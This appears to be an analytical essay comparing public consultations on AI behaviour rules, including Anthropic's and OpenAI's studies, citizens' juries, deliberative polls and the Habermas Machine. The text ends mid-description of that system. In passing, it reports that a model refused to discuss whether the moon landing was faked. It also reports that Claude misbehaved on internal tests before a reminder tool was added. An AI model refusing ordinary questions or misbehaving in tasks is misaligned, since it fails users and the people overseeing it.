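Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The "Public" and "Standard" models scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The Public model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a social bias test, especially for disability.

Human raters slightly preferred the Standard model on harmlessness. It scored 22 Elo points higher, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call the difference only just statistically significant, while Anthropic's post about the project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, reports no significant difference.

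The researchers had no direct way to measure whether the Public model followed the public's principles, so none of these tests shows whether it did. Some of its replies fit the principles. For example, when asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained at length why scientists think it was real, while the Standard model refused to answer.

On survey questions about politics, however, the Public model's answers were two to three percentage points less similar to those of real Americans in every political group. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the model declined to give an opinion more often. This needn't count against the consultation, because the participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, and one that follows their rule will answer less like people who hold political opinions.

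### Public input to Claude since 2023

The Public model was an experiment, and its constitution did not replace Claude's. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it added one principle from the project, encouraging respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution that explains its reasoning to Claude. Anthropic names its own employees as the lead authors. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that outside experts from fields such as law, psychology and philosophy helped, and W Magazine's *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* mentions two Catholic priests. Amanda Askell, the document's primary author, told W Magazine that she hopes to extend the consultation to the main religious groups and political perspectives in the United States and then to other countries.

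Anthropic has since begun consulting religious groups. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes talks with scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which Anthropic hopes "might inform" the constitution. In one conversation, scholars who study how people form their characters discussed how a mentor can act as an outside conscience. This led Anthropic to give Claude a tool that returned a reminder of its ethical commitments in the middle of a task. Claude misbehaved markedly less on several internal tests, but Anthropic doesn't yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from pausing to use the tool.

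In 2023, Anthropic consulted a thousand people who couldn't talk to each other, and it now talks directly with a much smaller group. Conversation can bring out problems that a vote would probably miss. Askell recalls someone pointing out that Claude is hesitant to bring up religion when it discusses grief, although many religious people would find it helpful if Claude acknowledged their tradition. A participant in 2023 could have voted for "AI should be respectful" without anyone noticing this problem. But Anthropic chooses whom to invite to the talks, and it has made no commitment to act on what participants say.

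### OpenAI's study of rankings

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes how the company began by giving ten outside research teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of deciding rules for AI. Many teams found that people's views changed often, even from one day to the next. Some found that participants recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI, and most had serious trouble reaching people with limited access to digital technology.

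Collective Dialogues found a few people in every session who thought it was always wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions. Majority voting produced results that these people strongly disagreed with. It also showed that agreement was possible on some divisive topics. Its guidelines for American participants, including one on vaccine information, each won over 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

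OpenAI then set up its own team to collect public input and published the team's first large study in August 2025. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on about 1,000 people in 19 countries, who did not read the Model Spec. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 invented requests to a chatbot, on subjects where people might reasonably disagree about the best reply. Participants ranked four replies to each request and explained their choices. OpenAI had generated three of the replies to represent different opinions about how to answer, and the fourth was generated by its GPT-4o model.

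To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had another of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same replies according to the Spec. Participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. They disagreed with it most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI concluded that people largely agree with the Model Spec, but the agreement figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If it counts pairs of replies, two random rankings would agree on 50% of them. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it interpreted the Spec, so some of the agreement may reflect that training rather than what the Spec requires. Participants could also prefer the reply that the Spec favours for an unrelated reason, such as its friendlier tone.

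OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec and kept those that brought the ranker into closer agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher studied the responses and drafted the changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed. In one conversation, for instance, the researcher inferred that participants would want the chatbot to detect indirect signs of suicidal intent.

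OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, putting off others and rejecting the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible. The reviewers considered safety policy, product changes already under way and risks that the participants' answers could not reveal, such as mass manipulation under a more permissive rule. OpenAI also states that changes were less likely to succeed at higher levels of the Spec's hierarchy of instructions. The public therefore had the least chance of changing the rules that override all the others.

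OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged each case in isolation and did not weigh principles against each other. They might favour allowing erotica, for example, without considering children's safety or users who become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. OpenAI writes that better methods would give participants more context and "more time for deliberation". It also did not check its final proposals with them, so it may have misread what they wanted. It could have done so fairly easily, since 685 of the participants returned for a follow-up study.

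### How CoVal weights people's criteria

In the same survey, participants had also rated criteria for a good reply, besides ranking replies. The follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), released these criteria and ratings as a public dataset, which contains 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria after cleaning. When a user asks whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, for example, participants wanted the model to give evidence from real trials and not to hint that poor people are lazy.

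For each request, participants saw six criteria that OpenAI had prepared and rated them from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also write their own criteria and rate those, but nobody else saw what they had written. A reply earns points for each criterion that it satisfies:

points = mean rating × (number of raters)^¼

Hitzig and colleagues then divide the total by the highest total a reply could achieve. The fourth root gives more weight to criteria that more people rated, but the weight grows very slowly. The table compares the fourth root with two simpler rules, one that ignores the number of raters and one that adds up everybody's ratings.

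| Raters | Ignoring their number | Fourth root | Adding up ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 2 | 16 |
| 81 | 1 | 3 | 81 |

About 17 people took part for each request, so the second row is the most relevant. If 16 people give a prepared criterion an average rating of 5, it is worth 5 × 2 = 10 points, the same as a criterion that one participant writes and rates at 10. If the ratings were added up instead, the prepared criterion would be worth 80 points.

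The fourth root therefore protects unusual ideas, which makes sense here because each written-in criterion could have only one rater, however many people would have endorsed it. But it also gives a lot of power to participants who like writing. Someone who adds three criteria and rates each at 10 contributes 30 points, three times as much as the 16 people together.

Taking the mean can remove a criterion from the score even when every rater feels strongly about it. If half the raters give it 10 and the other half give it −10, its mean is zero. Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version, with equal weights and no more than four compatible criteria for most requests. They warn that this version often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

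### What a 60% success rate measures

Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on new replies to 140 of the requests. The 685 returning participants and 297 new ones each ranked three replies per request. When two replies had different scores, a given participant preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The scores predicted the group's ranking, an average of everyone's rankings, better than they predicted individuals' preferences. They put about 75% of pairs in the same order as the group did, compared with 60% for individuals. The two results are roughly consistent if, in a typical pair, 70% of people preferred the more popular reply. Even a score that always identified the more popular reply would then match individuals' preferences only 70% of the time, so the 60% should be compared with 70% rather than 100%.

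This is useful evidence that the criteria capture what participants liked, but not that they had good reasons for liking it. If everyone had misunderstood a request about medicine in the same way, their choices would be easy to predict. If they then discussed the request, discovered the misunderstanding and changed their minds, the old score would predict their new choices less well, even though the discussion had improved their thinking.

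To measure deliberative quality, a developer would need to look at what happens when people hear each other's reasons, perhaps by comparing their answers before and after, as researchers do for the Deliberative Reason Index. Hitzig and colleagues don't claim to have measured this. They present their criteria mainly as a way to see why a group preferred a reply, and warn readers not to treat the scores as an objective measure of quality. In one of their examples, a parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. One criterion rewards the model for encouraging the parent to express unconditional love. A critic who thinks the model shouldn't promote that as a norm can remove the criterion and see whether the ranking of models changes.

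### The two consultations on six dimensions

Participants could not answer each other in either consultation, so neither met the minimum standard for deliberation, which is an exchange of reasons. A score for closeness to the ideal would therefore be misleading, but a profile can still show where each process was strong or weak.

| Dimension | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Fair | Fair |
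| Equal voice | Good | Fair |
| Reason-giving | Poor | Poor |
| Information | Poor | Fair |
| Freedom from pressure | Good | Good |
| Influence on the rules | Poor | Fair |

**Inclusion.** Anthropic's participants were representative of American adults in age, gender, income and region. The researchers could not ensure this for race because the recruitment firm's tools didn't track it. They also invited only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because in pilots without this filter, many people had submitted confused or irrelevant statements. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But the filter required more than having heard of ChatGPT, so it probably excluded far more than the other 42%.

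OpenAI's sample covered many more countries, but about a third of its participants lived in the United States. Participants could write their explanations in their own language but had to be able to read English. Neither company's sample could include people who don't use the internet, and if OpenAI's grant teams were right about online recruits, both samples probably overrepresented people who are enthusiastic about AI.

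**Equal voice.** On Polis everyone could vote and, after 30 votes, make suggestions. The scoring formula gave each member of the smaller opinion group more influence, so if the groups had 800 and 200 members, a vote in the smaller group would count roughly four times as much as one in the larger. This departs from strict equality, but protecting a minority is a defensible reason to do so. OpenAI's participants had less equal influence, because some ranked replies to 20 requests and others to only 5. CoVal's weighting favours people who write their own criteria, although that affects the dataset and not the 2025 changes to the Model Spec.

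Participants exchanged few reasons in either process. Anthropic's participants read each other's statements, but these were mostly bare rules, and a vote doesn't show what the voter thinks is wrong with a rule. Anthropic describes Polis as a platform for online deliberation, yet Huang and colleagues list deliberation between participants as something future work could add. OpenAI's participants gave reasons for their rankings, but only researchers and models used them. If each participant had read a few explanations from people who ranked the replies differently and then ranked them again, OpenAI's study would have come much closer to a deliberation with little extra work.

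**Information.** Anthropic's participants had instructions and a page of frequently asked questions, but no examples of how a model would behave under a given principle, which Huang and colleagues suggest would have helped. OpenAI's participants saw concrete replies, so they could judge a rule by its effect on a single user. Habermas's principle (U) also requires people to consider what would happen if everyone followed the norm. For example, someone may think a single persuasive political message is harmless if they haven't considered a chatbot sending millions of them.

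**Freedom from pressure.** Participants in both processes answered alone, and Anthropic's researchers identified theirs only by random codes. The companies avoided pressure on participants by leaving out discussion, as with the feedback form for the Model Spec.

**Influence.** The public strongly influenced Anthropic's research model but had very little influence over Claude. OpenAI's participants influenced the Model Spec, which governs products that people use, but only where internal reviewers agreed. Both processes were therefore at L1 in the Democracy Levels framework. OpenAI's rating is the least certain in the table because a company can report both clarified wording and a changed principle as "adopted".

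Another evaluator might rate several of these criteria a step higher or lower. Neither process matches or beats the other on every criterion, unless someone disputes Anthropic's lead on equal voice. Both are weakest on discussion.

### Who decided what to discuss

Both companies chose the questions that the public answered. Anthropic asked for rules about how a chatbot should behave, so participants couldn't say much about who should be allowed to use it. The moderators removed a proposal to keep AI away from people with a criminal record. Huang and colleagues recognise that the public might also want a say in how AI companies are organised and governed, which their process did not cover.

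OpenAI controlled the agenda more tightly, since it selected the requests and generated the replies. A participant who thought all four replies were bad could write criteria for a better one but could not add a fifth reply to the ranking. Participants could object that the Spec omitted a subject only if one of the requests raised it.

Both methods also removed the issues that divided people most. For example, neither a statement putting the common good above individual rights nor one putting individual liberty above collective welfare won support from both of Anthropic's groups, so the public constitution took no position on either. Huang and colleagues left conflicts between principles for the model to resolve. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements to future research.

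Looking for agreement is reasonable when a company needs one set of default rules. But deliberation is most useful where people disagree and might learn from each other, and both methods left those questions to the company or its model. One of OpenAI's grant teams, Generative Social Choice, had developed an alternative that selects a few positions that together represent the range of opinion. A developer could ask a smaller group to discuss those positions, then publish the arguments along with its decision.

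### Records an outsider would need

Outsiders can criticise these consultations in such detail because the companies were unusually open. Anthropic published its data from before and after processing and listed its own subjective decisions, so an outsider can raise or lower the cut-off and see which principles enter the public constitution. OpenAI released its participants' responses and lists of the changes it did and did not adopt. An outsider would need the following records to rate a future consultation on all six dimensions.

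| Dimension | Record |
|---|---|
| Inclusion | How many people the company invited, screened out and lost along the way, and how they differed from those who finished |
| Equal voice | Every suggestion that moderators removed or reworded, with the reason, and the formula for combining the rest |
| Reason-giving | The reasons participants gave, which of them other participants saw, and any replies |
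| Information | All the instructions, examples and background material |
| Freedom from pressure | The terms of participation, including payment and confidentiality, and who could link answers to names |
| Influence | Every proposal, the reviewers' decision and reasons, and the wording of the rule before and after |

How participants influenced the rules is the hardest thing for an outsider to reconstruct. OpenAI published participants' answers and outlined why it had not adopted some proposals, but the review was internal, so outsiders have to rely on the company's summary. OpenAI could give a fuller record for its October 2026 revision of the Model Spec by publishing the comments it invited alongside its replies.

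Even a complete record of changes to the rules would not show whether the model follows them. At the event that the Harvard Gazette covered, Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, the company's internal think tank, said he could not promise that Claude follows its constitution 100% of the time. He raised the idea of a competition to find cases where it doesn't. A developer that adopts a rule from a consultation should also publish how often its model breaks that rule, preferably on test cases that participants helped to write.

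## Evidence from citizens' assemblies, juries and deliberative polls on AI

Participants in Anthropic's and OpenAI's consultations had no way to answer each other. Citizens' juries and deliberative polls exist largely to let people do that, so they should come closer to the ideal. An Australian jury on AI in healthcare and a deliberative poll that Stanford University ran with Meta did better on reason-giving and information. They did no better on inclusion, and the published accounts of them don't name any rule that changed as a result. OpenAI's survey, which involved no discussion, did lead to changes in the Model Spec.

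### Thirty Australians and a question about diagnosis

In early 2023, researchers led by the University of Wollongong asked a citizens' jury when, if ever, Australian health services should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. A citizens' jury is a small citizens' assembly, usually of 25 to 35 people. *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* (Carter, Aquino and colleagues, 2024) describes this jury as the first nationally representative deliberation to make general recommendations on the subject.

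The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits people for such events, wrote to 6,000 randomly chosen households. Only 109 eligible people replied, or 1.8%. An algorithm picked 31 of them to match the population by gender, age, ancestry, education and place of residence. Two withdrew and one replacement joined, so 30 people started. Two of them missed the final meeting because of illness.

To make it possible for people to take part, the organisers paid each juror $1,015, covered travel, accommodation and meals, lent out computers, and taught people to use Zoom. As a result, 40% of the jurors had no qualification beyond school, compared with 45% of the population.

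The sample still had gaps. Only one adult per household could join, so people who lived alone had a better chance of selection than those who lived with other adults. The organisers excluded anyone who couldn't speak English in a group, although such patients may be among those an AI system serves worst. One juror was Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander, which almost exactly matches the group's 3% share of the population, but one person cannot represent much of the variety within it. Carter and colleagues also accept that people who agree to take part are probably more civic-minded than average.

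The jury lasted 18 days. For the first 15, jurors met online and exchanged messages. They watched four short videos in which experts explained what medical AI is, how doctors judge evidence about screening, and what the benefits and risks might be. The experts checked each other's drafts and answered jurors' questions. After ten days the jurors listed what they still didn't know, and the researchers looked for material to fill the gaps. The jurors then met in Sydney for three days and wrote their recommendations in their own words. Each juror spent at least 24 hours on the task, far longer than it takes to vote on a list of statements.

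To pass, a recommendation needed support from 24 of the 28 jurors present (86%). Fifteen passed, 13 of them unanimously. The jury asked for a national charter on AI in healthcare and an independent body to manage it, and wanted regulators to approve only systems that perform at least as well as current practice. One juror opposed making diverse training data compulsory, because a specialised dataset might serve a minority better. Carter and colleagues point out that this juror shared the majority's aim and disagreed about how to achieve it, a distinction that a vote on the statement alone would not have shown.

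The videos and case studies concerned screening and diagnosis, but many of the jurors' recommendations also covered AI in healthcare generally. The ideal allows participants to broaden a question they find too narrow, but they may then be less well informed about the broader question.

### What the C-JuRI checklist measures

*Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods* (Frost, Aquino and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Citizens' Jury Rigour and Improvement framework (C-JuRI), designed to assess a citizens' jury as a whole, not only its transcript or its participants' satisfaction. The researchers turned the OECD's evaluation guidelines into 77 items under 14 criteria and tried them out on the healthcare jury.

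Frost and colleagues take a mirroring view in their framework. They accept that no jury can be ideal, but hold that the closer a jury comes to the ideal, the easier it is to argue that its conclusions represent the public's considered views. They therefore tie every criterion to a reason from deliberative theory. Lafont disputes that a jury's conclusions can represent the public's considered views, however good the jury is.

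| Criterion | Items | Why the ideal calls for it |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable purpose | 4 | Decision-makers should be able to use the recommendations and should commit themselves to a response. |
| Clear, unbiased framing | 3 | Nobody with a stake in the answer should steer it through the question. |
| Outside help with the design | 4 | Subject experts keep the information accurate, and policy experts keep the question relevant. |
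| Transparency and governance | 7 | The public should be able to scrutinise the process. |
| Representativeness | 6 | The jury needs the range of views and experience found in the community. |
| Facilitation | 6 | Facilitators should draw everyone in without passing on their own opinions. |
| Online tools | 8 | Poor equipment shouldn't exclude anyone, and software shouldn't obscure how the jury reached its result. |
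| Evidence and speakers | 10 | Good information corrects mistakes and reduces the advantage of the better educated. |
| Quality of judgement | 11 | Participants should give reasons and consider other people's. |
| Knowledge gains | 3 | Informed opinions deserve more weight than uninformed ones. |
| Opportunity to speak | 3 | Otherwise the recommendations repeat the inequalities outside the room. |
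| Respect and understanding | 5 | People share their views more freely when others listen. |
| Free decision-making | 4 | Neither coercion nor unequal power should determine the outcome. |
| Privacy | 3 | Anonymity protects jurors from improper influence. |

Evaluators survey the jurors, read the transcripts, and examine documents such as minutes and planning papers, so one kind of evidence can correct another.

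C-JuRI leaves out most of the OECD's third step, impact. Evaluators check whether the organisers planned to involve decision-makers and told jurors how the recommendations would be used, but not whether anyone acted on them. Even a perfect result would therefore provide little evidence of the recommendations' influence.

### Strengths and faults of the healthcare jury

Frost and colleagues found evidence that the jury met 67 of the 77 items. One item did not apply, and six were survey questions they thought of too late to ask. Of the 70 items they could check, the jury failed three.

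All three failures concerned openness. The organisers did not publish the names of the expert group that influenced the design or tell jurors who had chosen the evidence, and the people who chose it did not publicly declare any conflicts of interest. The evaluators found these faults in the documents, whereas they counted all 30 survey items as met. This is a good argument for looking beyond participants' own ratings, because jurors are unlikely to complain about a conflict of interest that nobody has mentioned to them.

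Frost and colleagues marked 11 of the items that passed as having room for improvement. Nearly a third of jurors felt they had too little time, yet the item on time still counts as met. Eight jurors did not find the online message boards an easy way to talk to each other. Three of the 28 didn't think everyone had an equal chance to speak, and six wrote that some people talked more than others. Few policymakers had taken part in designing the jury, and none of those responsible for the relevant policies had promised to respond to it.

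At the start, 11% of the jurors felt knowledgeable or very knowledgeable about AI, and by the end 86% did. Their support for AI also grew, but Frost and colleagues doubt that the growth in support is evidence of learning, since people can learn a lot without changing their opinion.

A list of met items is a weak measure of how close a jury came to ideal deliberation. Frost and colleagues say they often couldn't tell how fully the jury had met an item. The transcripts covered more than 30 hours, but for each item the evaluators saw only the one or two passages that illustrated it best. Two excellent exchanges would be enough to show that jurors weighed trade-offs, even if most of the discussion was repetitive. Eight items concern online tools and only three concern the opportunity to speak, so treating 67 out of 77 as a composite score gives the tools more weight than equal voice.

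### Scoring one's own jury

Three of the four researchers who scored the jury had worked on it. One had been its lead moderator, and two had helped to plan and moderate it. They invited the fourth to give an independent view, but she belonged to the same research centre. The four discussed the evidence in three one-hour meetings in 2025. They were knowledgeable and reported their own oversights frankly, but the lead moderator was helping to decide whether the moderation had been inclusive.

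This matters most for freedom from pressure, where the survey had gaps. After the trial, Frost and colleagues added questions that asked jurors whether:

- the question put to them was unbiased;
- observers stayed out of the process;
- facilitators avoided pushing them towards a conclusion;
- the evidence covered everything important;
- they felt able to suggest changes to the process;
- the organisers respected their privacy.

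Most of these concern what the organisers might have done to influence the jurors. Without the answers, the evidence for neutral facilitation is mainly that the facilitators had been told to be neutral. The jury may well have performed adequately on all six, but its organisers can't show this.

They also added checks on documents and transcripts, which they could apply immediately because the records still existed. For future juries, they decided to remove the word "equal" from a question about whether everyone had equal opportunities to express their views. They reason that people needn't all speak for the same length of time. That is true, but a juror who had one chance to speak all weekend could agree with the new wording, so it will be worse at detecting the problem that six jurors complained about.

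Frost and colleagues recommend that an independent evaluator observe future juries as they happen. Until then, the team's scores are best read as a careful self-assessment supported by published evidence.

### Meta's poll in four countries

Deliberative polls can include far more people than a jury. In October 2023, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta held one on how AI chatbots should treat their users. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* that 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States deliberated over a weekend, each country separately and in its own language. A control group of another 1,108 people answered the two surveys but did not deliberate.

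The polling company YouGov interviewed about 16,000 members of its online panels, and 9.4% of them took part. The jury's rate was only 1.8%, but YouGov's panel members had already signed up to answer surveys. The participants also seem to have been unusually familiar with AI. About 60% of the Americans among them had used ChatGPT or something similar, roughly the share of all Americans who had heard of ChatGPT that March. Chang and colleagues weighted the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education and call them generalisable to each country, but that weighting can't correct for an interest in technology.

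Participants received background material and arguments for and against 38 proposals, all vetted by an advisory committee. They discussed the proposals in small groups on Stanford's video platform, which has an automated speaking queue, and each group agreed on questions for an expert panel.

Participants rated their support for letting a chatbot use a person's past conversations without telling that person, on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).

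| Country | Before | After | Change | Control group's change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.08 | 4.02 | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Germany | 4.14 | 3.23 | −0.91 | −0.45 | −0.46 |
| Spain | 5.04 | 4.34 | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.49 |
| United States | 5.11 | 4.15 | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |

Opposition among American participants rose from 36% to 52%. But it also rose by more than a third as much in the American control group, which had no discussion. In Germany, the control group's opinion moved half as far as the participants', and the difference between them isn't statistically significant. Without control groups, researchers would have attributed all of the change to the event.

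Most opinions moved much less. Chang and colleagues compare participants with controls on 36 proposals in each of the four countries, which makes 144 comparisons. Thirty of the differences are statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about seven. One is a rise of almost a full point in Spanish support for letting chatbots use past conversations if users know about it and can delete their history. Chang and colleagues say that opinions that didn't move are still considered judgments, because participants kept them after hearing the objections. That may be right, but the opinions would also have stayed the same if participants had ignored the objections.

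The German comparison needs extra caution because participants and controls differed from the start on 13 of the 36 proposals. For example, participants were initially 1.1 points more opposed than controls to letting informed users treat chatbots however they like, including as romantic partners, and then became about half a point less opposed. Some of that shift may have occurred because chance differences between groups tend to shrink when measured again.

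The share of participants who thought AI in general had a positive impact also rose in all four countries, for example from 50% to 54% in the United States and from 66% to 75% in Spain. This result suits companies that sell AI, so a comparison with the control group would be useful, but the published comparison covers only the proposals.

### Feeling informed and being informed

Unlike the jury's organisers, Stanford tested what participants knew, using five factual questions that the briefing materials answered. Scores rose on every question in three countries and on four of the five in Brazil. The share of German participants who knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate rose from 40% to 60%.

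Participants' knowledge was still low after the weekend. Only 24% of the Americans and 21% of the Spaniards could say what kind of data developers use to train a language model, which is relevant to several of the proposals about sources and bias. The Australian jurors had much longer to learn and may have learned more, but the fact that 86% of them felt knowledgeable doesn't show that they did. The two events would have been easier to compare if participants in both had answered both sets of questions.

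Participants in all four countries rated the small-group discussions above 8 out of 10. These ratings are the only scores for discussion quality that Chang and colleagues report. They didn't code the speeches or calculate a Deliberative Reason Index, and they left the analysis of participants' arguments to later reports. The ratings show that people found the event worthwhile, which matters if organisers want them to come back, but participants might rate a pleasant conversation just as highly if nobody in it disagreed.

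Participants rated both the healthcare jury and the 2023 poll. The jury's organisers also scored it, and the poll included a knowledge test. No outsiders scored either one.

### Later polls and what sponsors did

Stanford and Meta repeated the exercise with nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and a control group of 1,033. The participants discussed how proactive and humanlike AI agents should be, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). Other consultations on AI rules have mostly missed these countries.

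In November 2025 six companies (Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal) took part in a joint poll of 503 people from the United States and India on AI agents. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were happy for agents to handle low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to agents handling these if the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. They also preferred agents that ask users about their cultural norms to agents that guess.

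Academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing for balance. One of them was the Collective Intelligence Project, Anthropic's partner in 2023. It was also advising the group of companies, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*. The C-JuRI item on conflicts of interest is meant for cases like this one, though the Project's dual role doesn't show that the briefing was slanted.

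The sponsors' public responses were warm but vague. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", meaning they supported what Cohere was already doing. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists the findings and calls public consultation an important step, but names no product or policy that Meta changed. The joint poll therefore appears to be at L1 in the Democracy Levels framework, like Meta's earlier forums. Neither Stanford's announcement nor Meta's summary gives participants' ratings or any other score for the discussions.

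*Deliberating the Algorithmic Future*, a critical study of citizens' juries on AI ethics, warns that a jury can be internally egalitarian and still serve a top-down system. It examines whether such juries transform existing arrangements or merely affirm them. If a sponsor welcomes only the findings it already agreed with, it is using the public to affirm its plans.

In October 2025 Stanford held a poll that took its agenda from a law rather than a company. Participants considered the proposals in a Colorado law about algorithms that make decisions on matters such as jobs, healthcare and housing. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. Because the law was already written, participants could judge specific duties for developers and for the businesses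 that use their systems. But the Colorado sample is small. If half of the 52 participants supported a duty, the true figure for the state could easily be anywhere from 36% to 64%.

Civil-society groups have also organised juries. Saintraint (2025), in *IPPOSI Citizens' Jury on AI in Healthcare*, describes one run in late 2024 by IPPOSI, an Irish platform for patients' organisations, scientists and industry. The 24 jurors met over 12 weeks and made 25 recommendations. A researcher could compare these with the Australian jury's 15 to see which conclusions the two juries reached separately, if she allowed for the different evidence each had heard.

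### What discussion gained and cost

Both 2023 events meet the minimum standard for deliberation because participants could answer each other. They can therefore be profiled on the same rough scale as the developers' consultations.

| Dimension | Healthcare jury | Meta's poll |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Fair | Fair |
| Equal voice | Fair | Good |
| Reason-giving | Good | Fair |
| Information | Good | Fair |
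| Freedom from pressure | Fair | Fair |
| Influence on the rules | Poor | Poor |

The poll's rating for equal voice is based on the platform's design, because Chang and colleagues don't report how long each person spoke. The poll might deserve a "good" for reason-giving, but its rating is cautious because nobody has published the evidence.

The jury did clearly better than the developers' consultations on reason-giving, but its members were somewhat less free from pressure. It was also smaller. Thirty people are enough for a good argument but too few to include more than one person from most minorities. The poll avoided that problem by dividing a large sample into small groups, but each person had only a weekend to consider 38 proposals.

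The poor scores for influence come from organisers' lack of control over the rules, not from the discussion. OpenAI's survey changed the Model Spec because the company that ran it also owned the rules. The Australian researchers were freer than a company to choose their question and experts, but they had no rules of their own to change and had to hope that somebody in government would listen. A developer that sponsors a poll can act on the result immediately, but it also has the strongest motive to shape the briefing. An organiser could get more of both independence and influence if an independent body designed the process and the developer promised beforehand to answer each recommendation with reasons.

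### Proposals from 2026

Recent proposals would give assemblies larger or more specialised roles, but none of the events described here tested whether assemblies could perform them.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore has proposed a global assembly on the pace of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. This would strengthen inclusion, because people everywhere will live with the effects and very few of them have any say in how fast companies proceed. It would also let the public discuss whether to build a system, not only how it should behave once built. Its weak point is influence, because much of the power to slow down lies with American companies and their government, yet only about 40 of 1,000 members would be Americans if the assembly reflected the world's population. Those companies and the government could ignore the assembly unless they had agreed to its authority in advance.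 Relying on interpreters and briefings in many languages would also make it harder to give members an equal voice and equal information.

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier proposes a council that would select constitutions for AI models rather than draft them. Choosing between finished texts demands less of members than writing one. It would also give fluent writers less of an advantage, so members might have a more equal voice. A single choice is harder to cherry-pick than a list of fifteen recommendations, which could increase the council's influence if the developer had to accept that choice. But members would lose the right to introduce their own proposals, which Habermas's rules guarantee. Whoever supplies the texts would also gain power over the result, since a company could submit the constitution it wanted alongside two that nobody would choose.

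A third argument is that assemblies are suited to setting values and reviewing conduct, but not to diagnosing incidents. Suppose a hospital's AI system misses several tumours. Engineers have to find out whether the training data, a software update or the scanner caused the errors, and a vote by 28 citizens would not help them. Citizens can still decide how many missed tumours are too many, and later judge whether the hospital kept its promises. The Australian jury's recommendations fit this division fairly well, since the jury told health services to monitor and report harm and left the investigating to others.

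Dividing the work like this improves the information behind each decision, because people decide only what they can reasonably learn about. But assembly members lose some influence, because the experts who describe what went wrong also affect who gets the blame. If engineers describe the missed tumours as a "data problem", an assembly may never ask why the hospital bought the system. Its members would need the right to question the investigators, much as the Australian jurors could send their experts more questions, and to ask for a second opinion.

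## AI mediators and simulated participants

Researchers have built AI tools that might let as many people as a survey reaches discuss an issue the way a jury does. Some draft a statement that a whole group can accept, some manage the queue of speakers, and some speak in a person's place.

These tools are a hard test for the rival views of closeness. On the mirroring view, a tool that improves inclusion, equal voice and reason-giving together is a clear gain. But a tool can also produce the signs of good deliberation when people haven't deliberated. A well-argued statement that everybody endorses normally suggests that people have listened to each other, though they may not have if a language model wrote it.

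### Fishkin's trilemma

Fishkin argues that three democratic goals conflict: participation (as many people as possible take part), political equality (everyone's voice counts the same) and deliberation (people think the issue through). *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of processes that achieve two of the three. A mass vote has participation and equality but no deliberation. An open online forum may have participation and deliberation, but organised groups and unequal access make it unequal. A deliberative poll has equality and deliberation but is hard to extend to very large groups.

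Much of the conflict comes from limited time. If 1,000 people each speak for five minutes, the meeting lasts 83 hours, and everyone spends nearly all of it listening. Small groups give everyone a turn, but then nobody hears the other groups. A language model can read 1,000 written opinions at once and report on them, which is why Tessler, Evans and colleagues think AI could ease the trilemma. Their main example is a system that several of them helped build at Google DeepMind.

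### How the Habermas Machine works

A system called the Habermas Machine looks for common ground in a group, such as five parents and teachers discussing whether a school's chatbot should give pupils finished answers to their homework.

1. Each person privately writes a short paragraph with an opinion and reasons.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. Another model, the reward model, reads each person's paragraph and predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
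4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the participants see the leading drafts.
5. They rank these drafts themselves, and each writes a critique of the winner.
6. The system uses the critiques to write revised statements, which the participants also rank.
7. They choose between the original winner and the revised one.

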